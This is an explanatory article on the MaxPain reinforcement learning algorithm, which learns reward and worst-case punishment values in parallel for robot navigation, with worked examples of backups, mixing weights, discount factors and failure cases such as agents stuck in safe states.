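# MaxPain: learning reward and punishment in parallel for safer robot navigation

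## Why learn punishment separately from reward

MaxPain is a reinforcement learning algorithm that separately predicts the most reward and the most punishment that could follow each action. *Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots* (Elfwing and Seymour, 2017) introduced it as a safer way for robots to learn and a framework for understanding how people learn from pain. Most reinforcement learning systems make a single prediction that treats punishment as negative reward. MaxPain learns its two predictions in parallel and combines them only when the agent chooses an action. Later researchers rebuilt it with deep neural networks and tested it on small wheeled robots in mazes, with punishment for hitting a wall.

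### Learning by trial and error

A reinforcement learning agent learns from the consequences of its own actions. The agent, say a robot in a building, is in some state s (its position or sensor readings) and takes an action a (forward, left, right). It then reaches a new state s′ and receives a number r, the reward, which can be negative. The agent's policy gives the probability of each action in each state. In the standard formal setting, the Markov decision process, the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action.

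Rewards that come later count for less. The discount factor γ, a number below 1, multiplies a reward once for every step of delay, and the agent tries to make the average of this sum as large as possible:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 5 that lies four steps away is worth 0.9⁴ × 5 now, or about 3.28. The action value Q(s, a) is the average discounted sum of rewards when the agent takes action a in state s and follows its policy from then on. Once the action values are right, the agent can act well by taking the action with the highest value.

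Getting these predictions right is harder, because outcomes arrive late. *Pain*, Seymour's review of pain as a learning signal, gives the example of five actions that end in pain, where the learner has to work out which one was the mistake. Temporal-difference learning handles this by updating predictions after every step instead of waiting for the end. The learner adds the reward it has just received to the discounted prediction for the state it has just reached, then moves its old prediction a fraction α of the way towards that target. Each such update is called a backup. Over many runs, backups pass information about an outcome to earlier and earlier actions, one step at a time.

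The two classic versions are Q-learning and SARSA:

Q-learning: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a) ]

SARSA: Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Q-learning and SARSA differ only in the next action that goes into the target. Q-learning uses the highest-valued action available in s′, whether or not the agent goes on to take it. This is the best-case backup. SARSA, which stands for "state, action, reward, state, action", uses a′, the action the agent actually takes next, even if it is a bad one. Some bad actions result from deliberate randomness. Under the common "ε-greedy" scheme, described alongside Q-learning in *A Story of Two Streams* (Lin, Cecchi and colleagues, 2019), the agent takes a random action with a small probability ε and the highest-valued action otherwise. Without some randomness, it might never find anything better than its first success.

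The choice of backup matters near a hazard. Suppose a robot can step onto a ledge where one of its four moves sends it over the edge (−1) and the other three end the run safely (0). With γ = 0.9, Q-learning values the step onto the ledge at 0.9 × 0 = 0 however often the robot moves at random, because it counts only the best next move, which is harmless. SARSA with ε = 0.1 settles at an average of about −0.02, because one move in ten is random and one random move in four goes over the edge. For a robot that still moves entirely at random, the average is −0.225.

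### Collisions as negative reward

Engineers who want a robot to avoid collisions usually attach a negative reward to each collision and leave the learning algorithm unchanged. *Improving Robot Motor Learning with Negatively Valenced Reinforcement Signals* (Navarro-Guerrero, Lowe and Wermter, 2017) describes this as the normal practice, with no special treatment for punishment. A typical example is the baseline learner that Okada (2004) trained for an office robot in *Real World Robot Navigation by Two Dimensional Evaluation Reinforcement Learning*. It received a reward of −1.0 for a collision, −0.01 for each move and 5.0 for reaching the goal.

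This example uses those values but ignores the small penalty for moving and lets the robot continue after a scrape (Okada's robot had to start again). One route reaches the goal in two moves, but the robot scrapes a door frame on the first. The other takes five moves, with no scrapes.

| Route | Single value | Reward part | Pain part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scrape, then goal | 3.5 | 4.5 | −1 |
| Five clean moves | 3.28 | 3.28 | 0 |

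The single-signal learner chooses the route with the collision because the later gain offsets the early loss, and the resulting value of 3.5 doesn't show that the route includes a collision. The learner has done what the designer asked, and any collision penalty above about 1.22 would have made it take the collision-free route. But that threshold depends on these two routes and this goal. Doubling the reward for arriving, for example, raises it to 2.44. A designer who wants the robot to avoid door frames in general has to guess a penalty that works in buildings the robot has not yet seen.

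Learning punishment separately from reward can change the robot's behaviour only if the two values have different weights, discount factors or backups. If they are learned for the same policy with the same discount factor and then added with equal weight, they sum to the original single value, and the robot makes the same choices as before.

Learners that estimate values from features of a scene instead of looking them up in a table are an exception, and most robots learn this way. Some features predict harm, while others signal that an expected harm will not come, as when a predator's call is very faint. Connor and Trappenberg (2013), in *Avoiding Confusion between Predictors and Inhibitors in Value Function Approximation*, showed that a single-value estimator tends to mistake the second kind of feature for a predictor of reward. In simulations with 50 training examples, they used one estimator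 for reward and another for punishment, each with a floor at zero, and subtracted the second from the first. This sharply reduced errors when the training data held few cases in which the reassurance outweighed the threat. Without the floor, two estimators did about as badly as one. Given enough data, the single estimator also learned the difference, so the benefit applies to learning from little experience.

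Plain negative rewards help robots on some tasks but not others. Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues trained neural networks to work out which joint movements bring a robot's hand to a target, and found that punishment in its usual form could worsen everything they measured: the accuracy of the reach, the simulated tissue damage and the number of moves. They also review an earlier reaching experiment by Tamosiunaite and colleagues, in which a penalty for hitting the joint limits sped up learning.

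### The dangerous early phase

A learner of this kind finds out that an action is harmful by taking it. At the start, every entry in its value table is typically zero, so it has no basis for preferring the corridor to the wall. Negative rewards then push it towards actions it has not tried, because after one bump the action that caused it has a value below zero, while the untested actions are still at zero. Piccolo, Dalla Libera and colleagues used this effect deliberately in *Pain and Self-Preservation in Autonomous Robots*. Their simulated prey animal received only negative rewards, for being close to a predator. To encourage early exploration, part of its controller scored every unexplored action at zero, the highest possible value, which could do no physical harm in simulation.

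The best-case backup adds to the problem because it doesn't carry a penalty back to earlier states as long as a safe action is available. A Q-learner that falls off a ledge from one square learns to avoid that move from that square. The step onto the next square along the ledge still has a value of zero, so the learner must fall again to learn about the drop there.

In Okada's experiment, success rates began to climb after some 200 to 300 epochs, each of at least a thousand learning trials, and every trial that did not reach the goal ended in a collision. Okada trained the learner on recorded sensor readings, partly because a real robot is too slow and too costly to maintain for that much trial and error. Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025) write more generally, in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, that robots that learn from experience, like animals, have to explore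 without destroying themselves or others. They suggest that a separate punishment system might help, for instance by setting a lower bound on losses.

### The question Elfwing and Seymour asked

Robots typically have one controller that treats punishment as negative reward, whereas some evidence suggests that the brain has a separate system for punishment. Neurons can't fire at negative rates, which makes it hard for them to represent negative numbers, and the brain may have evolved a second population of cells to work around this. That would be no reason to design robots the same way, because computers store negative numbers as easily as positive ones. Elfwing and Seymour asked whether there is also a "computational rationale" for predicting reward and punishment separately, one that would apply to a machine.

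The MaxPain paper argues for learning punishment separately from reward because learning best-case predictions, as Q-learning does, "does not always achieve the safest behaviour". The ledge is one example. Best-case predictions are useful for reward because the agent intends to pursue it, but harm mostly comes from unintended moves, and an agent makes many of those while learning. The paper therefore proposes learning "what to do" from best cases and "what not to do" from worst cases in parallel, then combining the two.

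One reason to use two channels is that a single value cannot be backed up using both the best case and the worst case. With a worst-case backup, the agent can fail to pursue its goals, because one pointless move available beside a reward of 5 is enough to reduce the predicted value to zero. A best-case backup makes the ledge look safe. SARSA is a compromise within one channel, but it becomes less cautious as ε shrinks, and it still allows a large reward to offset the penalty for a collision.

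The evidence from neuroscience is suggestive but mixed. Midbrain dopamine neurons fire in bursts when things go better than expected and drop below their background firing rate after missed rewards and punishments, which leaves little room to signal how bad an outcome was. Imaging studies that Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues review link punishment learning more to the insula and the lateral orbitofrontal cortex, and reward learning more to the striatum, the amygdala and the medial orbitofrontal cortex. But the striatum also responds to losses. When people learned which pictures predicted a chance of winning or losing money, striatal activity followed the prediction errors for both, with regions towards the front relatively selective for gains and regions towards the back for losses. Piccolo and colleagues report an ongoing dispute over avoidance. Experiments have found striatal signals for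 successfully avoiding pain but no consistent signal for the punishment itself, which would fit a brain that treats safety as a kind of reward and has no separate controller for harm. Lee and Seymour take the opposite view in *Decision-making in brains and robots*, citing evidence for separate systems that track best-case and worst-case actions.

### Earlier learners with two channels

Others had separated reward from punishment before 2017. Okada, Yamakawa and Omori (2001), in *Two Dimensional Evaluation Reinforcement Learning*, proposed a learner with one predictor for each, and Okada's office robot used the same design. The robot's discount factors were 0.9 for reward and 0.1 for punishment, so a goal three steps away kept 73% of its weight and a collision three steps away kept 0.1%. The punishment factor was low on the reasoning that a robot that avoids distant obstacles will hardly move.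 The difference between the two prediction errors, which Okada called utility, adjusted the robot's preferences among actions. The sum of their sizes, called interest, set how randomly it acted, so larger errors of either kind led to more exploration.

The result shows that adding a second channel does not necessarily make a robot safer. The office had a wide, roundabout passage and a shortcut about 95 cm across, for a robot 60 cm in diameter. The conventional learner took the wide passage at least 95% of the time and reached the goal more often than the two-channel learner. The two-channel learner found the shortcut and collected more reward per step by using it. When Okada loaded its policy into the physical robot, seven runs out of ten reached the goal and three ended in collisions. Here the separate punishment signal, which had a very short horizon, led to more exploration and a quicker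 route but made the robot somewhat less safe.

Balkenius and Winberg (2008), in *Fast Learning in an Actor-Critic Architecture with Reward and Punishment*, used a separate "Punish" module to learn which actions led to punishment in particular arrangements of obstacles and to suppress those actions. According to Navarro-Guerrero and colleagues, this reduced the number of steps needed to solve a maze. Lowe and Ziemke (2013), in *Exploring the relationship of reward and punishment in reinforcement learning*, kept independent values for reward and punishment. As an action's punishment value grew, it inhibited the reward value of the same action.

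MaxPain added the worst-case backup. In *Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning with Maximum Entropy*, Wang and Uchibe (2024) trace the two-channel idea to Okada's design and identify this "min" operator as the difference between MaxPain and the otherwise similar Hybrid Reward Architecture, which splits a reward into components and learns a value for each. The operator matters because a separate punishment channel can still produce optimistic values. Split Q-learning, a later design by Lin and colleagues, weights reward and punishment differently but uses the best-case backup for both. On the ledge, its pain value for stepping out would be 0, as in ordinary Q-learning, while MaxPain's would be −0.9.

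## The MaxPain algorithm step by step

A MaxPain agent keeps two tables of values, each with an entry for every action in every state. The reward value Q⁺(s, a) estimates the discounted reward that can follow action a in state s, and is never below zero. The pain value Q⁻(s, a) estimates the discounted punishment that could follow, and is never above zero, so −2 is worse than −1.

The original update rules below come from *Computational Characteristics of the Striatal Dopamine System Described by Reinforcement Learning*, in which Fujita, Yagishita and colleagues (2020) programmed MaxPain to compare it with their own model of learning in the brain. They say their version uses the same rules as the 2017 paper. It stores pain as a positive amount and subtracts it. If pain is instead stored as a number at or below zero, the subtraction becomes an addition.

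### One step of learning

Suppose the agent has just taken action a in state s, received the signal r and arrived in state s′. It then does the following:

1. Split the signal into a reward part, r⁺ = max(r, 0), and a pain part, r⁻ = min(r, 0). A goal worth 5 gives r⁺ = 5 and r⁻ = 0. A bump worth −1 gives r⁺ = 0 and r⁻ = −1.

2. Update the reward value, using a learning rate α⁺ and a discount factor γ⁺:

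   Q⁺(s, a) ← Q⁺(s, a) + α⁺ [ r⁺ + γ⁺ max Q⁺(s′, ·) − Q⁺(s, a) ]

3. Update the pain value, using its own learning rate α⁻ and discount factor γ⁻. Here a* is the worst action available in s′:

   Q⁻(s, a) ← Q⁻(s, a) + α⁻ [ r⁻ + γ⁻ Q⁻(s′, a*) − Q⁻(s, a) ]

4. Combine the two values for each action b available in s′, using a mixing weight w between 0 and 1:

   Q_c(s′, b) = w Q⁺(s′, b) + (1 − w) Q⁻(s′, b)

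5. Choose the next action by softmax, which gives each action b a probability proportional to exp(Q_c(s′, b)/τ). The temperature τ is a positive number. When it is low, the agent nearly always takes the action with the highest combined value. When it is high, the agent chooses almost at random.

The agent carries out the chosen action and starts again at step 1. If s′ ends the run, there is no later reward or punishment to predict, so the two targets are just r⁺ and r⁻.

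Step 2 applies ordinary Q-learning to the reward part alone. It can also use SARSA, as in Fujita and colleagues' version. Wang and Uchibe say that Elfwing and Seymour tried the two-channel scheme with both methods.

Both tables can change after any step, even one without a collision. A collision-free move has r⁻ = 0, but if it brings the robot next to a wall, its pain target is γ⁻ times the pain value of hitting that wall. Moves that have never caused a collision can therefore get a negative pain value.

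The split in step 1 can hide a punishment because it works on the total signal. If a robot scrapes a door frame (−1) at the moment it reaches a goal worth 5, then r is 4, and the split gives r⁺ = 4 and r⁻ = 0, which leaves no record of the scrape. A designer who wants to keep it has to supply reward and punishment as two signals from the start. The split would also count a small penalty on every move, such as the −0.01 that Okada gave the baseline learner, as pain.

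### Which next action counts as the worst

Step 3 needs a worst next action, and there are two versions of the rule for finding it. Fujita and colleagues use the action with the lowest combined value, which in their version is the plain sum of the two:

target = r⁻ + γ⁻ Q⁻(s′, a*), where a* is the action with the lowest Q⁺(s′, ·) + Q⁻(s′, ·)

Deep MaxPain, a neural-network version that Elfwing later developed with Jiexin Wang and Eiji Uchibe, looks at pain alone:

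target = r⁻ + γ⁻ min Q⁻(s′, ·)

Later summaries obscure this difference. For example, *Regularized Reward-Punishment Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Uchibe, 2026) attributes a "min" operator for negative rewards to MaxPain, which a reader would naturally take to mean the Deep MaxPain rule.

The two rules can pick different actions. Suppose the two routes from the door-frame example are the only actions available where the robot now stands. The scraping route has a reward value of 4.5 and a pain value of −1, which sum to 3.5. The clean route has 3.28 and 0, which sum to 3.28. The robot has just made a painless move to this spot, and γ⁻ is 0.9. Under Fujita and colleagues' rule, the worst action is the clean route, because its sum is lower, and the pain target for the move is 0.9 × 0 = 0. Under Deep MaxPain's rule, the worst action is the scraping route, and the target is 0.9 × −1 = −0.9.

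So the combined rule can miss a hazard that lies on the way to a large reward, which is where a robot is most likely to meet one. Fujita and colleagues' claim that their rule lets the pain value learn to predict the worst case is true only when the most painful action also has the lowest combined value. From the same experience, the combined rule can never produce a more pessimistic pain value than Deep MaxPain's, and often produces a less pessimistic one.

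Before the robot has found any reward, though, every reward value is zero and the two rules give the same result. They start to differ as nonzero values spread from the goal through the reward table. The choice of rule should therefore matter little in the dangerous early phase, and more once the robot has learned the way to the goal.

The combined rule also makes the pain table depend on the reward table. If a designer uses the weighted sum from step 4 to find the worst action, the pain table depends on w as well. In the door-frame example, the scrape has the lowest combined value only when w is below about 0.45, so the pain target would be −0.9 at w = 0.4 and 0 at w = 0.5, even with the same walls and goal. Wang and Uchibe (2026) describe earlier methods, including MaxPain, as training the two channels largely independently. That description fits Deep MaxPain, but it doesn't quite fit the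 original MaxPain if Fujita and colleagues reproduced the 2017 rules faithfully.

### Adding the two values

*Parallel Reward and Punishment Control in Humans and Robots* describes the combination as a "multi-attribute" policy, in which the agent scores each action on two attributes and adds the scores. The agent ignores pain at w = 1 and reward at w = 0. Setting w = 0.5 ranks actions in the same order as the plain sum but halves the differences between their scores, so the temperature must also be halved to keep the same choice probabilities.

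The introduction to Wang and Uchibe's 2024 paper describes the combination as Q⁺ with −Q⁻, but the paper later treats Q⁻ as negative. Negative pain values should be added to Q⁺, because subtracting them would make the robot steer toward walls.

On its own, w does much the same thing as a collision penalty. With Deep MaxPain's pain target, changing w ranks the actions exactly as multiplying every penalty by (1 − w)/w would. At w = 0.45 that ratio is about 1.22, the same penalty at which the single-signal robot in the door-frame example switched to the clean route. But w is more convenient to adjust. With a best-case target for reward and Deep MaxPain's target for pain, neither target contains w, so an operator can make a trained robot more cautious by lowering w, without retraining it. A single-signal learner would have to relearn its values under the new penalty.

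Adding the values also doesn't limit harm, because a large enough reward outweighs any given amount of pain unless w is zero. A separate pain table would allow such a limit, for example by ruling out every action with a pain value below −1. That would be one way to build the lower bound on losses suggested in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*, but it is not part of the five steps.

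The weight is also hard to interpret if the two tables are on different scales. In the mazes that Wang and Uchibe used in 2024, reaching the goal earned a reward of 5 and hitting a wall brought a penalty of 0.5. Although w = 0.5 weights the two tables equally, an immediate goal then counts ten times as much as an immediate bump. The bump outweighs the goal only if w is below 1/11, or about 0.09.

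Normalising the values first, so that both tables have a similar range, deals with this. For example, dividing the reward values by 5 and the pain values by 0.5 makes one goal and one bump balance at w = 0.5, though pain values can still exceed that of a single bump because a robot can hit the same wall repeatedly. Normalising would also have helped in the door-frame example, where doubling the reward for arriving doubled the penalty needed to keep the robot off the frame. If the designer divides the reward values by the largest reward, doubling every reward leaves the normalised values unchanged.

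But normalising also removes useful information about the size of the original penalties. A robot whose only hazard is a cushion and a robot whose only hazard is a stairwell would end up with the same scaled pain values, even if their original penalties were very different, and the designer would have to express the difference through w. Normalising separately in each state is riskier still, because a small chance of pain in an otherwise safe place gets the same scaled value as a certain collision somewhere else. Fujita and colleagues left normalisation out, and list this among their changes to the original algorithm. Deep MaxPain turns each table into action probabilities and mixes those, which avoids adding raw values.

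They also attached values to squares of the grid instead of to moves. Two moves into the same square then share one value, so bumping into a block of wall from one side also lowers the value of hitting it from the other.

### Separate learning rates and discount factors

Two discount factors let a designer set how far ahead the robot looks for reward and for pain. Fujita and colleagues used 0.95 for reward and 0.5 for pain. Five steps away, a reward keeps 77% of its weight and a collision keeps 3%, so walls affect the robot's choices only when they are close. For Deep MaxPain in the 2024 mazes, Wang and Uchibe used 0.99 and 0.9, which leaves 95% and 59%, so walls affect that robot's choices from much further away. Okada used 0.9 and 0.1, which gave the shortest horizon for pain of the three. In all three cases, the horizon for pain is shorter than the horizon for reward.

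The two learning rates set how much a single experience changes the reward and pain values. Fujita and colleagues used 0.1 for both, while Wang and Uchibe used 0.025 for reward and 0.001 for pain. In a lookup table with a fixed target, a value covers half the distance to its target in about 27 updates at a rate of 0.025 and in about 690 at a rate of 0.001. A low pain rate keeps one freak collision from making the robot avoid a corridor permanently. However, the robot may also hit a wall many times before the pain value changes much, which is a bad tradeoff if each collision does damage.

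This freedom adds more settings to tune. MaxPain has six, while Q-learning with softmax has three (a learning rate, a discount factor and a temperature). Wang and Uchibe observed in their maze experiments that the relative performance of the methods was sensitive to settings of this kind, so a comparison between MaxPain and a single-signal learner partly reflects how well the experimenters tuned each one.

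### A robot bumps a wall

A robot is in front of a narrow doorway. It can go through, which leads to a larger reward but sometimes ends in a bump, or it can go around. A bump gives a punishment of 1 and leaves the robot where it was. The values before the bump are invented for this example. Fujita and colleagues used the same learning rates (0.1), discount factors (0.95 for reward and 0.5 for pain) and temperature (0.5), and also did not use normalisation.

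| Action | Q⁺ before | Q⁻ before | Q⁺ after | Q⁻ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through | 1.6 | −0.4 | 1.592 | −0.48 |
| Around | 1.2 | −0.1 | 1.2 | −0.1 |

The robot tries to go through and hits the frame. The signal is −1, so r⁺ = 0 and r⁻ = −1. Since the robot hasn't moved, s′ is the same state as s, and both targets use the values in the table.

For reward, the best next action is to try the doorway again, so the target is 0 + 0.95 × 1.6 = 1.52. The reward value moves a tenth of the way from 1.6 to 1.52 and becomes 1.592. It falls a little because the bump delayed the reward by one step.

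For pain, Deep MaxPain's rule uses the lowest pain value, −0.4, so the target is −1 + 0.5 × −0.4 = −1.2. The pain value moves a tenth of the way from −0.4 to −1.2 and becomes −0.48. Fujita and colleagues' rule would instead compare the sums, which are 1.2 for going through and 1.1 for going around. It would treat going around as the worst next action because its sum is lower. The target would then be −1 + 0.5 × −0.1 = −1.05, and the pain value would become −0.465.

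The effect on behaviour depends on w. With w = 0.8, which favours reward, the combined values after the bump (under Deep MaxPain's rule) are:

Through: 0.8 × 1.592 + 0.2 × −0.48 = 1.178

Around: 0.8 × 1.2 + 0.2 × −0.1 = 0.940

With w = 0.2, which favours avoiding pain, they are −0.066 for going through and 0.160 for going around. Softmax turns these into the following chances of trying the doorway:

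| Mixing weight | Before the bump | After one bump | After ten bumps in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| w = 0.8 | 62.7% | 61.7% | 53.4% |
| w = 0.2 | 42.1% | 38.9% | 20.1% |

Both robots learn the same values from the same bumps. After ten bumps, the robot with w = 0.8 still prefers the doorway, while the robot with w = 0.2 tries it about one time in five. That chance never reaches zero, because softmax gives every action some probability.

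### Two futures in one number

MaxPain's combined value is based on two different assumptions about what the agent will do next. The reward part is calculated as if the agent will go on to take the most rewarding actions, and the pain part (under Deep MaxPain's rule) as if it will go on to take the most painful ones. By contrast, a fully learned value in ordinary Q-learning describes one future, in which the agent acts as well as possible.

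Suppose a corridor leads to a junction with two exits, both of which end the run. One gives a reward of 5 and the other a punishment of 1. With a discount factor of 0.9 for both channels, stepping up to the junction has a reward value of 4.5 and a pain value of −0.9, and their plain sum is 3.6. But at the junction, the exits have combined values of 5 and −1, so at a temperature of 0.5 the robot takes the painful exit only about six times in a million. Its actual average return from the step is therefore very close to 4.5.

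A policy that takes the good exit five times in six would earn exactly 3.6. If the two discount factors are equal, there is always some randomised policy that matches the sum in every state. The robot doesn't follow that policy or learn towards it.

When reward and pain have different discount factors, even this can fail. With 0.95 for reward and 0.5 for pain, the combined value one step before the junction is 4.25, which matches the value for a robot that takes the good exit 90.5% of the time. Two steps before the junction, it is 4.26, which matches a rate of 94.8%. No single policy at the junction can produce both values. The reward value and the pain value each still correspond to a possible course of behaviour, but their sum is only a score for ranking actions.

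As a result, an agent that always takes the action with the highest combined value may not earn the most reward on average, even after unlimited practice. For example, with both discount factors at 0.9 again, a side door that leads one step later to a certain reward of 4.5 is worth 4.05. It has no pain value, so it beats the junction's combined value of 3.6. The robot gives up 0.45 to avoid an exit that it would almost never take. The side door is the better choice only for a robot that would take the painful exit by mistake more than one time in twelve, which is plausible if the robot is still learning or has unreliable steering.

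## What a worst-case pain value measures and how it shapes behaviour

Under Deep MaxPain's rule, the pain value of an action is the discounted punishment an agent would collect if it took that action and then always acted to maximize punishment. The robot isn't meant to act this way, so the value isn't a forecast of the punishment it will receive. In 2024, Wang and Uchibe computed pain values for a maze small enough that we can work out by hand what each value includes.

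### The values in a small maze

The maze is a 9×9 grid in the shape of a U, with an inner wall between the start and the goal. The agent can move in four directions or stop. Hitting a wall brings a punishment of 0.1. Nothing else is rewarded or punished, including reaching the goal, which ends the run. The discount factor is 0.9. Wang and Uchibe used value iteration, which starts from a known map and repeats the backup for every action in every square until the values settle, so neither luck nor exploration affects the result.

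With the worst-case backup, values settled at −1 for squares beside a wall, −0.9 for those one step further out and −0.81 for those two steps out. With the best-case backup, the value of every square settled at 0.

The first figure comes from hitting the same wall forever. A bump leaves the agent where it was, so a pain-seeking agent can bump again on the next step, and the value P of its square has to satisfy

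P = −0.1 + 0.9 P, which gives P = −0.1 / (1 − 0.9) = −1.

No value can be lower than −1, because no single step carries a penalty above 0.1. One step further out, the agent can't bump into the wall immediately, so its most painful move is to the square next to the wall, which gives a value of 0.9 × −1 = −0.9. Two steps out, the value is 0.9 × −0.9 = −0.81. In general, a square d steps from the nearest wall-side square has the value −γᵈc / (1 − γ), where c is the penalty for a bump.

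So a value of −1 represents ten bumps, although a real robot would probably bump once and move away. Nearly half of the total comes from the eighth bump onwards.

The best-case backup gives 0 because it assumes that the agent will take the least painful action available. Every square has a harmless action, even if it is only "stop", so the predicted pain is 0 + 0.9 × 0 = 0. The bump itself still has a value of −0.1, but this doesn't affect the value of any other action. Zorowitz, who uses models of this kind to study anxiety, explains that under this assumption a danger that can be avoided later poses no threat now. The prediction of 0 is correct for a perfectly careful agent, but it gives no useful warning until the agent is one move from the wall.

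The difference shows up in the values of single actions. These are the values for an agent beside a wall with open space on its other side:

| Action | Worst-case backup | Best-case backup |
|---|---|---|
| Hit the wall | −1 | −0.1 |
| Stop, or move along the wall | −0.9 | 0 |
| Step away from the wall | −0.81 | 0 |

An agent that avoids pain using the worst-case values in the first column moves away from the wall until no neighbouring square is better. An agent using the best-case values in the second column avoids only the move that hits the wall and has no preference among the others. When Wang and Uchibe let agents learn the same maze by trial and error, the best-case learner likewise wandered at random throughout.

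If every move works as intended, both columns prevent all collisions, so the margin from the wall adds no protection. The margin helps when the agent makes mistakes. An agent that picks a random action on one step in ten will bump into the wall on 2% of the steps it spends beside a single wall, and on none of the steps it spends in the open.

The table also shows that the ten imaginary bumps mostly cancel out when the options are compared. Hitting the wall is 0.1 worse than stopping, a difference equal to the penalty for one bump, and stopping is 0.09 worse than stepping away. All the options share the large negative level, so only the differences between them affect the choice.

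### When an action ends the run

The shared level no longer cancels if one of the actions ends the run, because that action's value doesn't include it. This follows from the update rule, though Wang and Uchibe's maze had no such hazard. Suppose there is a stairwell beside the wall, and a fall scores −0.5 and ends the run. The pain values are then −1 for hitting the wall, −0.9 for stopping, −0.81 for stepping away and −0.5 for the fall. The pain-avoiding policy chooses the fall, because a single large harm has a better value than the endless scraping that the worst-case backup predicts for any agent still in the maze.

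The designer would have to set the penalty for the fall above 0.81, over eight times the penalty for a bump, before stepping away became the better choice. Shortening the pain horizon also fixes the problem. With a pain discount factor of 0.5, endless scraping has a value of only −0.2, so the fall, at −0.5, is the worst action. The best-case backup ranks the fall last whenever its penalty is larger than that of a bump.

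Safe exits cause a milder problem. Moving into the goal has a pain value of 0 because the run ends there, but the worst-case backup never passes that 0 on to the surrounding squares, just as the best-case backup doesn't pass on danger. A pain-avoiding agent therefore enters the goal if it is already next to it, but its pain values don't guide it there from further away.

### Bad choices and bad luck

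The pain value is pessimistic about what the agent will do next, but not about chance. Each update's target uses the worst action in the state the agent actually reached, and over many updates the targets average over the states that chance produces.

Suppose a wet floor and the ledge from the earlier example can each cause a harm of −1 that ends the run, and the discount factor is 0.9. Crossing the wet floor carries a 1% chance of a fall and otherwise ends the run safely, so its pain value is −0.01. Stepping onto the ledge has a pain value of −0.9, which is ninety times worse, even though a competent robot would never fall from the ledge and can't reduce its chance of falling on the wet floor.

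*Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains* (Klima, Bloembergen and colleagues, 2019) uses a framework that divides a backup into two operations, one for the agent's choice of action and one for the random transition to the next state. Ordinary Q-learning takes a maximum over actions and an average over next states. Deep MaxPain's pain channel replaces the maximum with a minimum and keeps the average.

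*Natural and engineered safe reinforcement learning* (Mahajan and Seymour, 2026) sorts other cautious methods by what they guard against. A learner that optimises "conditional value at risk" uses the average of the worst outcomes, say the worst 5%. For the wet floor, that 5% contains all of the falls, so the value is −0.2 instead of −0.01. A robust method takes the worst case over a set of plausible models of the world. If the chance of a fall could be as high as 3%, it would use −0.03. In this scheme, worst-case backups over the agent's own actions guard against uncertain future control. They suit a robot whose main danger is its own unfinished learning, but they offer little protection from a sensor that fails one time in a thousand. Some safe-learning methods instead use reachability values, which make the opposite assumption, that the agent will act as well as it can, and record whether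 it can still avoid harm.

### Whether the values settle

The pain values converged in the maze, and in theory they will converge elsewhere too. If two pain tables differ by at most some amount, their lowest values in any state also differ by at most that amount. Each backup therefore reduces the largest gap between the tables to at most γ times its previous size, so repeated backups lead to the same final table from any starting values. In the U-maze, a table that starts at zero has a largest error of 1, which falls below 0.1 after 22 full sweeps and below 0.01 after 44.

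*Robust Temporal Difference Learning for Critical Domains* adapts an earlier proof by Szepesvári and Littman to show that values learned from experience converge for any fixed blend of maximum and minimum, including the all-minimum case used by Deep MaxPain's pain channel. The proof requires bounded rewards, learning rates that shrink at a suitable pace, and an agent that keeps trying every action in every state. For a pain table, the last condition means the robot must keep hitting walls. A robot that avoids pain won't do that, and the resulting shortage of painful experience became a problem in the neural-network versions.

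The proof does not apply to the combined rule in Fujita and colleagues' version of MaxPain, where the worst action is the one with the lowest sum of reward and pain. In the door-frame example, the scraping route had a reward value of 4.5, and the clean route had a reward value of 3.28 and no pain. If the scrape has a pain value of −1.21, the clean route has the lower sum, so the target uses its pain of 0. If the scrape's pain value is −1.23, the scraping route has the lower sum, so the target uses −1.23. A change of 0.02 in one pain value therefore moves the target by more than 1, and the squeezing argument fails. The values may still settle in practice, but this theorem doesn't guarantee it.

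### Pain that practice doesn't remove

The worst-case pain value depends on the place and what the robot could do there, however well the robot behaves. A robot that has driven past the same wall ten thousand times without touching it still has a pain value of −0.9 for driving past. Each clean pass pulls that value towards 0.9 times the value of the worst action in the next square, which is still −1 for hitting the wall. Under SARSA, the value would climb towards zero as the robot's random moves became rarer.

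This is partly an advantage. Mahajan and Seymour argue that a punishment-specific value system keeps a memory of harm that later rewards can't overwrite, however large. That is true under Deep MaxPain's rule, but only partly true under the combined rule, where rewards also affect the pain table. The memory is also protected from the robot's own good record, but that protection comes from taking the minimum and would disappear if the separate pain channel used SARSA.

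The value also doesn't reflect how many of the available actions are harmful. In the U-maze, a square beside one wall and a corner square beside two have the same value, −1. On a bridge, for example, two of the four moves from each square might go over the side, which gives −1 and ends the run, while reaching either end finishes the run safely. With γ = 0.9, the worst-case pain value of stepping onto the bridge is −0.9, whether it is one square long or a hundred. The expected pain value for a robot moving at random would be −0.45 for the one-square bridge and about −0.62 for a very long one. A robot choosing between the two bridges on worst-case pain has no reason to prefer the short one, even if poor steering makes it more likely to fall off the long one.

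The worst-case value of any action is at least as pessimistic as the random-move value, which is already too cautious for many tasks. In *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017) split a task among several values and compared ways of learning them. They point out that values based on random future moves would make an agent avoid crossing a bridge. They tested the methods in a maze game where touching a ghost gave a reward of −10 and eating a fruit gave +1. The agent with random-move values was inefficient near the ghosts and only rarely ate all the fruit.

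Laroche and colleagues proposed instead that each value predict what follows under the whole agent's policy. They proved that this leads to the best overall policy if every channel has full information about the state. A pain channel built this way would predict the robot's actual pain, which would be almost none beside a familiar wall. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) had shown something similar for channels that learn by SARSA, and found that overall behaviour is worse when each channel learns by Q-learning.

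### Getting stuck in a safe place

When the trial-and-error agent in the U-maze used the worst-case backup, it reached the goal quickly in early episodes, but later it found two "safe anchoring states" and stayed in them for long periods. On a square two steps out from the wall squares, stopping has a value of 0.9 × −0.81 = −0.729. Moving to another such square has the same value, and moving towards a wall has a value of −0.81. The agent got no reward for reaching the goal, so it had no reason to leave.

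A reward should pull the robot out. In a wide corridor, even a small reward will do so, because all the squares along the middle have the same pain value and the slightest difference in reward moves the robot forward. This is harder where the corridor narrows.

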